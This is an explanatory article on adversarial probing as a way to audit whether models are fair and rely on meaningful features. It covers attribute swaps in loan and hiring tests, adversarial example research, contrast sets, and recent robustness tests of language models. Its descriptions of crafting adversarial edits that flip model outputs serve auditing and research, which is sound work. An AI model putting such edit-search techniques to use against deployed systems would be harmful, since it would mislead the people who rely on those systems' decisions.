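# Can adversarial probing show that a model's behaviour is fair and semantically sensible?

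## What is an adversarial probe, and what would a fair and sensible model do when probed?

An adversarial probe is a test in which an auditor edits the input to a machine-learning model, then checks whether the model's decision changes when it should and only when it should. Auditors run such tests on models that score loan applications, screen job applicants or judge the tone of a text. They worry that a model may treat people differently because of their race or sex, or that it may base its answers on features that have nothing to do with the task. The auditor usually needs no access to the model's internals and compares only its outputs for the original and edited inputs.

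### Why accuracy is not enough

For testing, a model is a function that takes an input, such as an image, a row of a table or a page of text, and returns an output, such as "approve" or "deny". During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the function until its outputs match the known answers for a large set of examples. Developers then measure the model's accuracy on a test set, which contains examples from the same source that were not used in training.

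A high score shows that the function returns right answers on inputs of that kind, but not how it gets them, because many different functions can return the same answers on the same examples. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a toy task, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the task: going by shape, counting the white pixels (moons are smaller), or going by location. All three do well on test images with the same layout, so the score cannot show which one the network learned. When the researchers moved the shapes around, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned location.

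The same thing happens with real models. Geirhos and colleagues describe image classifiers that recognise cows on grass but miss them on a beach, and a pneumonia detector that did well on scans from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The detector had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on its scans, and predicted pneumonia largely from that hospital's pneumonia rate. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes it as well documented that models get high benchmark scores through such spurious correlations.

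The problem can be even harder to spot in text models. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested BERT, a language model they had trained to label film-review sentences as positive or negative. BERT correctly labelled 91.5 per cent of the benchmark sentences containing a negation. But it was wrong 74 per cent of the time on simple sentences the researchers wrote themselves, along the lines of "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great". Despite its benchmark score, BERT had not learned to handle negation in general.

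The same doubt applies to a lending model. If repayment and neighbourhood are correlated in a bank's records, a model that relies on neighbourhood may score as well on the bank's own test set as one that weighs income and debt.

### Pairs, flips and requirements

A *probe* is a deliberate edit that changes one thing in an input. The original and edited inputs form a *counterfactual pair*. If the model's decision differs between the two, that is a *flip*, and the *flip rate* is the share of pairs with a flip.

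We can judge whether a flip is good or bad only after deciding how the model should respond to the edit. Under an *invariance requirement*, the output must stay the same because the edit is irrelevant to the task. Under an *expected-change requirement*, the output must move in a stated direction because the edit matters. Ribeiro and colleagues took both ideas from software engineering and applied them to commercial products. When they swapped one place name for another in tweets to airlines, Google's sentiment model failed the invariance requirement on 20.8 per cent of the tweets. Adding an insult such as "You are lame" should have lowered the model's score or left it unchanged, but the score rose appreciably on 34.6 per cent of the tweets.

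Neither test requires the correct answer to the original tweet, so both take little effort to run. But the auditor must know whether the edit changes the correct answer. The theoretical literature calls the source of that knowledge the *oracle*, and in practice it is a panel of human judges. The panel's verdict is easy to predict when the edit changes a place name in a tweet. Unlike anger in a tweet, which anyone can see, future repayment isn't visible in a loan application, so tests of lending models rely heavily on prior agreement about which factors ought to count.

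Some of that agreement comes from law. A *protected attribute* is a characteristic, such as race, sex or religion, that should not affect the decision. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits creditors from discriminating on the basis of race, sex and other factors (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) turns this kind of rule into a specification, in which the auditor states whether the model should depend on each concept or be invariant to it. A credit model, for example, should be invariant to gender.

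An auditor can edit only the text or data that the model receives, not a person's race. A *cue* is the part of the input that signals a protected attribute such as race. It may be a name, a dialect or an explicit label. An *attribute swap* changes the cue and leaves the rest of the input alone. A *proxy* is a feature that is not itself protected but carries information about a protected attribute, as a postcode or college may. Because of proxies, a model that shows no bias when one cue is changed may still be biased. Cyberey and colleagues point to earlier work in which models looked unbiased when testers changed only explicitly gendered words, but showed bias in response to other words that imply gender.

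### The correspondence audit

Social scientists ran paired tests long before anyone ran them on models. In a correspondence audit, researchers send employers invented applications under different names and count the replies. Researchers in the United Kingdom were using the method by about 1970. The most famous American example is *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), in which the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 résumés.

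The economists took the names from Massachusetts birth certificates, choosing those that were far more common in one racial group than in the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested, and dropped names, including Maurice and Jerome, that people did not readily associate with the expected race. Résumés with White-sounding names received callbacks 9.65 per cent of the time and those with African-American-sounding names 6.45 per cent, a ratio of 1.5. Because the economists assigned names to résumés at random, differences in qualifications cannot explain the gap. They estimated that a White-sounding name increased callbacks by the same amount as eight more years of experience.

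In the same data, employers treated the two groups equally for 88.13 per cent of advertisements, mostly because they called nobody. They favoured the White names for 8.39 per cent (111 advertisements) and the African-American names for 3.48 per cent (46 advertisements). Because some employers favour the African-American names, one employer who rings Greg and not Jamal is weak evidence of discrimination. The finding depends on the imbalance across many advertisements.

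An employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice, so Bertrand and Mullainathan sent each employer different résumés and relied on random assignment to even out the differences. An auditor testing a model can submit the same application twice with only the name changed, because separate runs share no memory.

### What "adversarial" adds

The word "adversarial" comes from research on image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used an optimisation procedure to search for the smallest change to a picture that would make a classifier give a wrong answer. They found one for every network and image they studied, contrary to the natural assumption that a tiny change would not affect a good classifier's answer. The altered pictures were hard to tell from the originals by eye, yet a well-known network labelled a series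 of them "ostrich". The researchers named such inputs *adversarial examples*, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits them with the first empirical observation of the phenomenon. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) concluded that classifiers with excellent test scores "are not learning the true underlying concepts" that determine the correct label.

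These edits differ from ordinary noise because a search chooses them. Szegedy and colleagues tested a classifier on handwritten digits whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51 per cent of them right. Distortions of about 0.06, chosen by the search, reduced its accuracy to zero. The failures lie in small regions of the input space that random sampling almost never hits.

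Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, give the standard formula for what such a search measures, the robust error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\varepsilon}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x+\Delta)\neq y\}\right]$$

Here *f* is the model, *x* an input, *y* its correct label, and Δ an edit no larger than a limit ε. An input scores 1 if any permitted edit produces a wrong answer and 0 if none does, and the formula averages these scores over the inputs. Replacing the maximum over edits with an average would make the formula describe an ordinary test with random edits.

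The same difference applies to fairness. Suppose a lending model would turn down a certain applicant under exactly one of fifteen names. An auditor who tries one name at random has a one-in-fifteen chance of catching this, while an auditor who tries all fifteen always catches it. But the worst-case error doesn't measure how often the model fails, because it is 100 per cent whether the model fails every applicant under one of the fifteen names or under all of them. A search can show that a failure exists, but the auditor still needs a representative sample to estimate how often it would happen to real applicants. Fifteen names are few enough to try by hand, but larger spaces of edits need search algorithms.

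The limit ε used in the image work does not transfer to text and application forms. It is meant to keep edits too small to matter, but even a small edit can change the meaning. Tramèr and colleagues turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, and adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. For text and forms, the auditor has to define the permitted edits by what they mean.

### One loan application, four edits

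Suppose a bank's model approves an application from Greg Baker, who earns $80,000 a year and wants to borrow $300,000 for a house.

The auditor changes the name to Jamal Jones. This is an attribute swap, and the decision should not change. If the model now denies the loan, and such swaps mostly lead to denials across many applications, the auditor would suspect that race is affecting the decision. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, tested this swap on Gemma-3, an open language model from Google, using 1,500 pairs of synthetic mortgage applications that differed only in a racially associated name, and found no gap in approvals. That result is consistent with a model to which race makes no difference, but equally consistent with one that would respond to a cue other than the name.

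Next the auditor restores the name and cuts the income to $25,000. The loan is now twelve times the applicant's income, so the decision should change to a denial. If the model still approves the loan, it is probably giving income too little weight. Passing the name edit is then weaker evidence of fairness, because a model that approved everyone would pass it too. A smaller cut, to $78,000, need not change the decision, but no cut in income alone should turn a denial into an approval.

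The income edit is worth running under both names. Bertrand and Mullainathan varied the quality of their résumés as well as the names, and a better résumé raised the callback rate from 8.50 to 10.79 per cent for White names but only from 6.19 to 6.70 per cent for African-American ones. Employers responded to merit, as they should under an expected-change requirement, but much more strongly when the applicant had a White name.

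The third edit rewords the application, so that "earns $80,000 a year" becomes "has an annual income of $80,000". The meaning is the same, so the decision should be too. A different decision suggests that the outcome depends on wording. That is a defect in itself, and it also makes the name test harder to interpret, because changing a name changes the wording too. In the sentiment models that Ribeiro and colleagues tested, replacing neutral words with other neutral words caused failures on 9.4 to 16.2 per cent of tweets, depending on the model.

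Last, the auditor changes the postcode, and it isn't obvious whether the model's decision should change. The house secures the loan, so a lender has some reason to consider its location and how prices there move. But American cities are segregated enough that a postcode is also good evidence of an applicant's likely race. If the decision flips, the reason might be sound judgement about collateral, racial discrimination by proxy, or some of each, and the auditor can't tell which from the flip alone.

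*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on 8,373 real mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. Each model received every application twice, once with its own neighbourhood's figures and once with those of a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income. The applicant's finances stayed the same. Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7 per cent of the applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, but 34.0 per cent of the same applications in their White version. This gap, 20.6 points when calculated from unrounded figures, was the widest in the study. Mistral-7B showed almost no gap. Because the paired neighbourhoods had similar relative incomes, prudence about local wealth seems a weak defence of Llama's changed decisions. However, the prompt stated the minority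 share of the population as a percentage, which a postcode alone does not do. It also gave no credit score, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have made the models, all of them small, rely more on the remaining context.

A lender's legal duty is itself in dispute. On April 22, 2026, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) amended the rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page, the bureau removed the "effects test" and declared that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, which holds a lender liable for a neutral practice because of its unequal results. The law firm Orrick (2026) reads the new rule to mean that neutral criteria break the law only when they function as proxies for protected characteristics and a lender applies them with discriminatory intent. The rule took effect on July 21,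 but according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau. Rouzer (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community-development association sued to challenge the rule on October 29. If the effects test returns, a consistent pattern of decisions that flip when the postcode changes could support a claim by itself. Under the current rule, a claimant would also have to prove the lender's intent, which a probe that edits application forms does not measure.

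## How can edits show whether a model relies on meaningful features?

Editing the name on Greg Baker's application tests whether the model responds to something irrelevant, while editing the income tests whether it ignores something that matters. Running only one of these tests can mislead, because some ways of removing the first mistake produce the second.

### Sensitivity and invariance

Tramèr and colleagues gave both mistakes a formal definition. Let *x\** be an edited version of an input *x* that the model *f* classifies correctly. Write 𝒪(*x*) for the oracle's label of *x*, which is ⊥ if the input is garbage that nobody could label. The edited input is a *sensitivity-based* adversarial example if

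$$f(x^*) \neq f(x) \quad\text{and}\quad \|x^*-x\|\le\varepsilon$$

The output changes although the edit is small. The oracle does not appear in this definition, which simply assumes that no edit within the limit ε changes the correct label. An *invariance-based* adversarial example drops that assumption:

$$f(x^*) = f(x), \quad \mathcal{O}(x^*)\neq\mathcal{O}(x), \quad \mathcal{O}(x^*)\neq\bot \quad\text{and}\quad \|x^*-x\|\le\varepsilon$$

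In an invariance-based example, the correct label changes but the model's output stays the same. The definition limits the size of the edit because otherwise any digit that a classifier mistook for an 8 would count as an invariance-based example for every real 8.

Sensitivity-based examples are easier to find than invariance-based ones. A computer can search for them on its own, since it only has to compare two outputs. For an invariance-based example, a person has to look at the edited input and judge what it now is. This extra work is one reason most research has dealt with sensitivity-based examples.

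### A proof that held while the digits changed

Tramèr and colleagues tested how much this matters on a classifier of handwritten digits. For 87 per cent of the test images, the classifier's developers had proved that changing each pixel by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, could not alter its correct answer. The researchers looked for edits within that limit that would make a person see a different digit.

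Their automated method took a training image of a different digit, rotated, shifted and resized it to line up with the original, and then moved the original's pixels towards it as far as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also made 50 examples by hand, in an image editor that enforced the same limit. Forty people then labelled 100 images each, half of them unedited. On unedited digits, all of them gave the same answer for 98 images out of 100.

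At least 70 per cent of the labellers agreed on a new digit for 37 of the 100 automated examples and for 88 per cent of the hand-made ones. The classifier mostly kept giving the old answer. It agreed with people on 63 per cent of the automated examples (the paper's introduction gives 60) and on 12 per cent of the hand-made ones, about the same as a model that never changed its answer. The proof correctly guarantees that the classifier's output stays the same, but the output should have changed in the cases where people agreed on a new digit.

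Other classifiers built to resist adversarial examples also did badly. On the automatically generated examples that had changed people's minds, five of these networks agreed with people's new label between 8 and 27 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for an ordinary network. The researchers also trained a series of networks against edits of increasing maximum size, and networks trained with a higher maximum agreed with people less often.

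### Why curing one mistake can cause the other

Suppose a developer measures the size of an edit to the loan application by the number of characters it changes. Changing the applicant's name from "Greg Baker" to "Jamal Jones" then counts as a much larger edit than deleting one zero from an income of $80,000 to make it $8,000, even though the name is irrelevant to the loan decision and the drop in income is decisive.

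Suppose the developer trains the model to keep its decision under every edit up to some limit. Any limit high enough to cover the change of name also covers the missing zero, so the training teaches the model to approve a $300,000 loan to someone who earns $8,000. Lowering the limit to exclude the missing zero also excludes the change of name, so the training no longer prevents the model from changing its decision when only the name changes.

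In general, let ε\*(*x*) be the size of the smallest edit that changes the correct label of *x*. If the measure of size does not match human judgement, some harmless edit is larger than ε\*(*x*). Training up to a limit below ε\*(*x*) leaves the model exposed to that harmless edit, while training beyond ε\*(*x*) forces it to ignore an edit that matters.

A better measure of size would solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance *aligned* with the oracle if every input with the same correct label as *x* is closer to *x* than any input with a different label:

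$$\mathcal{O}(x)=\mathcal{O}(x_1)\neq\mathcal{O}(x_2)\ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{dist}(x,x_1)<\mathrm{dist}(x,x_2)$$

They then prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. Given the distance, you can build a perfect classifier by taking one labelled example of each class and giving any new input the label of the nearest example. This never errs because, by the definition, the nearest example is always from the correct class. Conversely, given a perfect classifier, you can build an aligned distance by setting the distance between two inputs to 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it does not.

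So an auditor can't expect a general formula that certifies which edits are harmless, because anyone who had one could use it to do the model's job. Individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar outcomes, runs into the same difficulty because it also needs a measure of similarity. But the definition of alignment is demanding, since it requires every 3, however oddly written, to be closer to every other 3 than to any 5. An auditor can often manage with much less by choosing a family of edits, such as name changes, for which people have already agreed on how the correct answer should be affected.

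A classifier can ignore such large changes and still do well on its test set because the digits in this dataset are centred, straightened and cleaned up, so digits that could be either a 3 or a 5 hardly occur. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the number of bright pixels predicts 8s fairly well in this dataset, even after edits of 0.4, though it is presumably a poor guide to whether a digit elsewhere is an 8. A network can rely on this feature without losing test accuracy. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training images brought the networks closer to human judgement, but those trained against large edits still did worse than the undefended one.

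### Patterns that predict but mean nothing to people

Counting bright pixels is too crude a rule to match human judgement. Models also pick up patterns too fine for people to see, which may explain why invisible edits work. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the model is responding to genuine information, although Szegedy and colleagues' "ostrich" pictures had looked like a malfunction.

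They define a *feature* as any function φ that assigns a number to an input. In a task with two labels, *y* = +1 or −1, a feature is *useful* if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\cdot\phi(x)\,]\ \ge\ \rho\ >\ 0$$

It is *robustly useful* if it still correlates with the label after an adversary has applied the worst permitted edit δ to each input:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}\,y\cdot\phi(x+\delta)\Big]\ \ge\ \gamma\ >\ 0$$

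A useful feature that fails the second condition is *non-robust*. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it doesn't favour ears and tails over an imperceptible texture that predicts "cat" equally well. An adversary can then alter the texture without changing the ears.

To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images that people would consider mislabelled. They started with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and picked a random target class for each picture. They made a tiny adversarial edit so that an existing network assigned the picture to the target class, then gave the picture that label. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat" but still look like a dog. A new network trained only on these pictures got 63.3 per cent of ordinary, correctly labelled photographs right, compared with 95.3 per cent for a network trained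 normally and 10 per cent for guessing.

Since the visible content of the pictures was almost unrelated to the labels, the new network must have learned mainly from the invisible edits, and what it learned also worked on real photographs. In a harsher version of the experiment, the target class depended on the original class, so every dog, for example, was relabelled as a cat. Anything the network learned from the visible content would now lower its test score, yet it still scored 43.7 per cent. The theory also explains why an edit designed to fool one network often fools others, since networks trained on similar data learn similar invisible features.

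Some objections concern how much this result shows. Gabriel Goh found that a little information about the visible content leaked into the random version of the experiment. This leak could explain a small part of the 63.3 per cent, but none of the 43.7 per cent, where the visible content was misleading. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful, so at least some adversarial examples are bugs. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that useful non-robust features are one cause of the vulnerability.

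Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tested whether an edit that fooled one network also shifted the answers of four copies trained from different random starting points. If it did, the edit probably exploited a pattern in the data. If only the original reacted, they called the edit an *adversarial bug*, meaning that it exploited a blind spot of that particular network. A slight random rotation, crop or change of colour restored the correct label about 86 per cent of the time for bugs, whereas ordinary adversarial images kept their wrong label about 95 per cent of the time. Larger edits mostly exploited features, but very small ones were often bugs, so a changed answer after a tiny edit may reveal little about what a model has learned from its data.

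A deeper objection is that a feature may be useful under only one way of training. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested non-robust features on networks trained without labels, for example by filling in missing patches of an image or removing noise from it. On CIFAR-10, images stripped down to robust features preserved at least 79 per cent of the accuracy that the same method achieved on normal images, whichever training method was used. Images with only non-robust features preserved as little as 31 per cent. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts peculiar to one way of training. The comparison is somewhat biased against these features, because the researchers extracted them from a network trained with labels. Still, a feature that reflects a real property of an object should be useful under more than one training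 method.

Crawford and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment and again got a network that worked on ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues had also filtered the non-robust features out of the training images and reported that ordinary training on what remained produced a fairly robust network. When Crawford and colleagues tried this, the network got only 2.0 per cent right under a standard attack, against 61.6 per cent for one trained directly to resist attacks. Filtering the data evidently does not remove all the features that people cannot see. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some of these features are fragments of meaningful patterns and look like noise only in isolation.

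### Wrong or merely alien?

A model that relies on a pattern nobody can see isn't obviously making a mistake if the pattern predicts well. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) objects to sorting every feature into signal or noise, and adds a third category, the *artefact*. A lens flare in a photograph reliably indicates where the light came from, so it isn't noise, but the lens produces it and it isn't one of the objects in the scene. Non-robust features might similarly be by-products of how networks process images.

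Non-robust features might also be real but beyond human perception. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see vivid contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us. We would be wrong to call those contrasts artefacts just because we can't see them. Buckner suggests two ways to tell real features from artefacts. One is to check whether very different methods find the same feature, and on that test Li and colleagues' later results count against non-robust features. The other is to change the feature and see whether the thing it is supposed to indicate also changes. If it does, the feature is more than an artefact. Buckner used to get visual migraines when cycling through a certain sunlit forest. The migraines perfectly predicted being in that forest, but treating them would not have changed the forest.

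An auditor can more readily call a changed answer an error when human judgement defines the correct answer. People decide what counts as a 3 or an angry tweet, so a model that changes its answer after an edit no person would notice is wrong, even if it used a statistically predictive pattern. Human judgement doesn't determine whether Greg Baker will repay his loan. A pattern in his application that means nothing to a loan officer might be sound evidence about repayment, so a changed prediction when that pattern is edited does not prove an error.

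There are still two good reasons to object to the pattern. It may stop working when conditions change, as the hospital token did when the pneumonia detector was used on scans from elsewhere. Or it may work because it carries information about race, in which case the objection is that the lender should not use it, however accurate its predictions are. The flip alone doesn't establish either objection, because the first also needs data from another setting and the second needs a rule about what information the lender may use.

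### Checklists and contrast sets

Researchers who work on text mostly avoided the problem of measuring distance by having people write the edits. Later work followed two proposals from 2020. In one, Ribeiro and colleagues, whose tests on tweets to airlines are described above, arranged their tests in a checklist. Its rows are abilities that a language model should have, such as handling negation or recognising names. Its columns are types of test, which include invariance tests, expected-change tests and simple cases with known answers. In a trial, practitioners who used the checklist wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those who did not.

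The same year, Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed *contrast sets*. They asked the experts who had built a test set to make small changes to its examples that usually altered the correct answer. Replacing a few words might turn a positive film review into a negative one. Across ten datasets, models did markedly worse on the edited examples than on the originals, by up to 25 per cent. Because the correct answer usually changes, a contrast set mainly catches models that keep the same answer when they should change it. A test made only of harmless rewordings would miss this failure.

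Both methods depend on human effort, and a published contrast set may also end up in the training data of later models. Recent studies have therefore looked for edits that a program can generate in large numbers, with the correct answer known in advance.

### Tests of language models in 2025 and 2026

The studies below are recent, but none of the models in them was released after September 2025. The results therefore come from systems more than a year older than the best ones of late 2026.

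Counting is a clean invariance test because the number of items in a list does not depend on what the items are. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka, 2026) presents WhatCounts, a benchmark that asks models to count the items in lists of addresses, chemical names, cities, people's names, phone numbers or symbols. The lists contained from a handful to several hundred items, with a clear separator and no duplicates. For each model, the researchers measured the gap in accuracy between the kinds of item it counted best and worst.

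The gap was 41 percentage points for OpenAI's o3 (April 2025), the only model to which the paper's headline figure of "over 40%" applies. The results imply gaps of about 24 points for Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025), 14 for DeepSeek-V3 and 6 for Kimi K2 (September 2025). Each accuracy was measured on about 80 lists, so chance might explain the smallest gap, but not o3's. The gap did not disappear when the researchers named the separator in the prompt or put a tag around each item, so the models were not simply losing track of where items began and ended.

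Ríos-García and colleagues also report that the most accurate models had the widest gaps. This can happen because a model has no gap if it miscounts every list or counts every list correctly. As models improve from the first extreme to the second, any gap must widen before it closes.

Meaning is a less certain cause of the gap than the paper's title suggests. To check, the researchers scrambled the fragments of text inside each item, which destroys the item's meaning but doesn't change the count. Accuracy changed substantially, which they took as evidence that meaning matters. But scrambling made little difference when the prompt also named the separator. In the appendix, they conclude that the models may be responding to the statistics of the text rather than its meaning. Either way, the models fail the invariance requirement, because neither meaning nor text statistics should affect a count.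 In lists of people's names, the gender of the names had no consistent effect.

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tests the opposite requirement, using 149 variants of 25 well-known riddles and logic puzzles. The variants look familiar but have different answers. In one, a man calls his dog from across a river on a hot day in pouring rain, and the dog arrives without a single wet hair and without using the bridge. Readers who know the original riddle will say that the river was frozen, but in this weather a better explanation is that the dog has no hair.

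Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report nearly perfect accuracy on the original puzzles. On the variants, with answers graded by people, o3 got 59.7 per cent right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4 and the older GPT-4o 29.5. They attribute many of the errors to "phantom recall", in which a model reproduces the memorised solution to the original puzzle. The fall in accuracy fits this explanation but does not establish it, because a variant may also be harder than the original or more loosely worded. Confirming phantom recall requires checking that the wrong answer matches the original puzzle's solution.

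Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026) made that check in *Beyond Surface Forms*, starting with logic problems that already had a translation into formal notation. A program changed one logical operator at a time, for example "or" to "and", or "left of" to "right of", and a solver worked out the new answer, so no one had to judge it by hand. A language model then rewrote the affected sentence in English. The researchers ran the problems on seven small open models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

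Some edits changed a premise but not the correct answer, and these barely moved average accuracy. On the FOLIO problem set, Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 81.2 per cent before the edits and 82.1 per cent after one of them. Yet the model went from right to wrong or from wrong to right on 16 per cent of the edited problems, and the changes in the two directions nearly cancelled out. The average also moved less than it should have, because problems that allowed no edit were still counted with their original answers. Comparing only the accuracy before and after would miss this instability, so probing studies compare each original problem with its edited version and count the flips.

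On FOLIO, edits that changed the correct answer lowered the accuracy of six of the seven models by 16 to 29 points, while single edits that preserved the answer moved accuracy by less than 6 points in either direction. On a second set of problems, about putting objects in order, the losses were smaller, and two models' accuracy hardly changed.

The models repeated the old answer on 16 to 42 per cent of the altered FOLIO problems, and Thatikonda and colleagues see this as a sign that some of them fall back on memorised answers. This is weak evidence, because a FOLIO problem has only three possible answers (true, false and uncertain), so a model guessing at random would repeat the old one a third of the time. The fall in accuracy is stronger evidence that these models did not reliably reach the right answer when the logic changed. Neither result shows whether the models had memorised the old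 problems or the altered ones were simply harder.

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) report another result that bears directly on fairness tests. In *Fragile Reasoning*, they edited 677 school-level arithmetic word problems without changing the answers, and counted how often a model went from a right answer to a wrong one. They tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, all from 2024 or earlier. Rewording numbers, such as writing "$5" as "5 dollars", made the answer wrong in 40 to 63 per cent of pairs of original and edited problems, depending on the model. Changing the characters' names did so in 18 to 27 per cent of pairs.

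The new names were chosen at random, not to contrast racial groups, and a person's race or sex doesn't affect how many apples are left. To distinguish this general fragility from discrimination in a loan test, an auditor would need a paraphrase baseline, which measures how often the decision changes under harmless rewordings of similar size.

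## Which definition of fairness does an attribute swap test?

A hypothetical hiring model ignores applicants' sex, rejects everyone with a career gap (a long spell without paid work) and accepts everyone else. Of the 100 women and 100 men who apply, 40 women and 10 men have a gap, so the model accepts 60 per cent of the women and 90 per cent of the men. When an auditor swaps "female" and "male" on all 200 applications and runs them again, no decision changes.

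Whether this model is fair to women depends on the definition of fairness, and usually on whether a career gap is a legitimate reason to reject someone. Researchers use four main definitions, and the swap directly tests only the narrowest.

### Indifference to the attribute itself

Write *A* for the protected attribute, *X* for everything else in the application and *f* for the model. The model is indifferent to the attribute if

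$$f(x,a)=f(x,a')\quad\text{for every } x \text{ and all values } a, a'$$

An attribute swap checks this equation one application at a time. The hiring model passes whether or not the gap is a legitimate criterion, because the swap doesn't change the gap.

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) discusses a cruder, related definition, "fairness through unawareness", which requires only that the model does not explicitly use the protected attribute. A developer can meet this requirement by deleting the column for sex. But the career gap is still a proxy for sex, because women make up half of the 200 applicants and 80 per cent of the 50 with a gap.

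### Individual fairness needs a measure of similarity

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave the standard definition of individual fairness. Let *M*(*x*) be the model's probabilities of accepting and rejecting person *x*, and let *d*(*x*, *y*) measure how different two people are for the purpose of the task, from 0 (interchangeable) to 1. The model is fair if, for every pair of people,

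$$D\big(M(x),M(y)\big)\le d(x,y)$$

Here *D* is the distance between the two sets of probabilities. For a yes-or-no decision, it is the difference in the chance of acceptance. If two applicants are 0.3 apart, their chances of acceptance may differ by at most 30 percentage points. Mathematicians call this kind of limit a Lipschitz condition.

Suppose the 200 applicants differ only in sex and in whether they have a gap, and that sex adds nothing to the distance. The model always accepts applicants without a gap and never accepts those with one, so their probabilities of acceptance differ by 1. It therefore meets the condition only if the distance between an applicant with a gap and one without is the maximum. If a gap is irrelevant to the job, that distance is 0 and the model is unfair to everyone it rejects, including men.

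A gap can also count for something in between, such as 0.3. The company may then accept everyone without a gap and 70 per cent of those with one, which would be 88 per cent of the women and 97 per cent of the men. The difference between the sexes shrinks from 30 points to 9. Dwork and colleagues prove that the largest difference in acceptance rates the condition allows between two groups equals their *Earthmover distance*, the least total change needed to make one group's make-up match the other's. Here, 30 per cent of the women would have to go from having a gap to not having one, and each change counts for *d*. This gives a distance of 0.3 × *d*, which explains both the 30 points and the 9. Whoever sets *d* therefore decides how unequal the outcomes may become.

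An attribute swap tests only pairs of applicants who differ solely in sex, and it assumes the distance between them is 0. It leaves out every pair in which only one applicant has a gap, and those are the pairs in dispute. Testing them requires an explicit measure of similarity and usually an algorithm to search for the worst violations. Even then, *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) points out that a sample of pairs can't guarantee the condition for a whole population. As with the name edit on a loan application, a model that accepts everyone passes under any measure of similarity.

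Dwork and colleagues expect a regulator to impose the measure or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and they want it to be public and open to revision. They call access to such a measure one of the most challenging parts of their framework. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) mentions an alternative by Ilvento, in which a human arbiter helps supply the judgements.

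The test gives the auditor a clear result but can't reveal that the measure is wrong, because the measure defines what counts as a violation. If a regulator sets the distance between applicants with and without a career gap at 1, the regulator will certify a model that turns away 40 women, even if most of them could do the job. Setting the distance at 0 would force an airline to treat a pilot who last flew six years ago like one who flew yesterday.

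### Counterfactual fairness needs a causal graph

Kusner and colleagues ask what would have happened to the same woman had she been a man, with everything that sex causes changed accordingly. To answer, they need a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An arrow from sex to career gaps, for example, means that being a woman makes a gap more likely, perhaps because women do more of the childcare. *U* stands for the background factors that the variables in the graph do not cause. Writing *Ŷ* for the model's decision, the definition is

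$$P\big(\hat Y_{A\leftarrow a}(U)=y \mid X=x, A=a\big)=P\big(\hat Y_{A\leftarrow a'}(U)=y \mid X=x, A=a\big)$$

The left side is the chance of decision *y* for a person as she is, and the right side is the chance for the same person if her sex were changed from *a* to *a′*. The calculation has three steps. We infer her background factors from what we know about her (*abduction*), set her sex to the other value (*action*), and work out what follows, including whether she would still have a gap (*prediction*).

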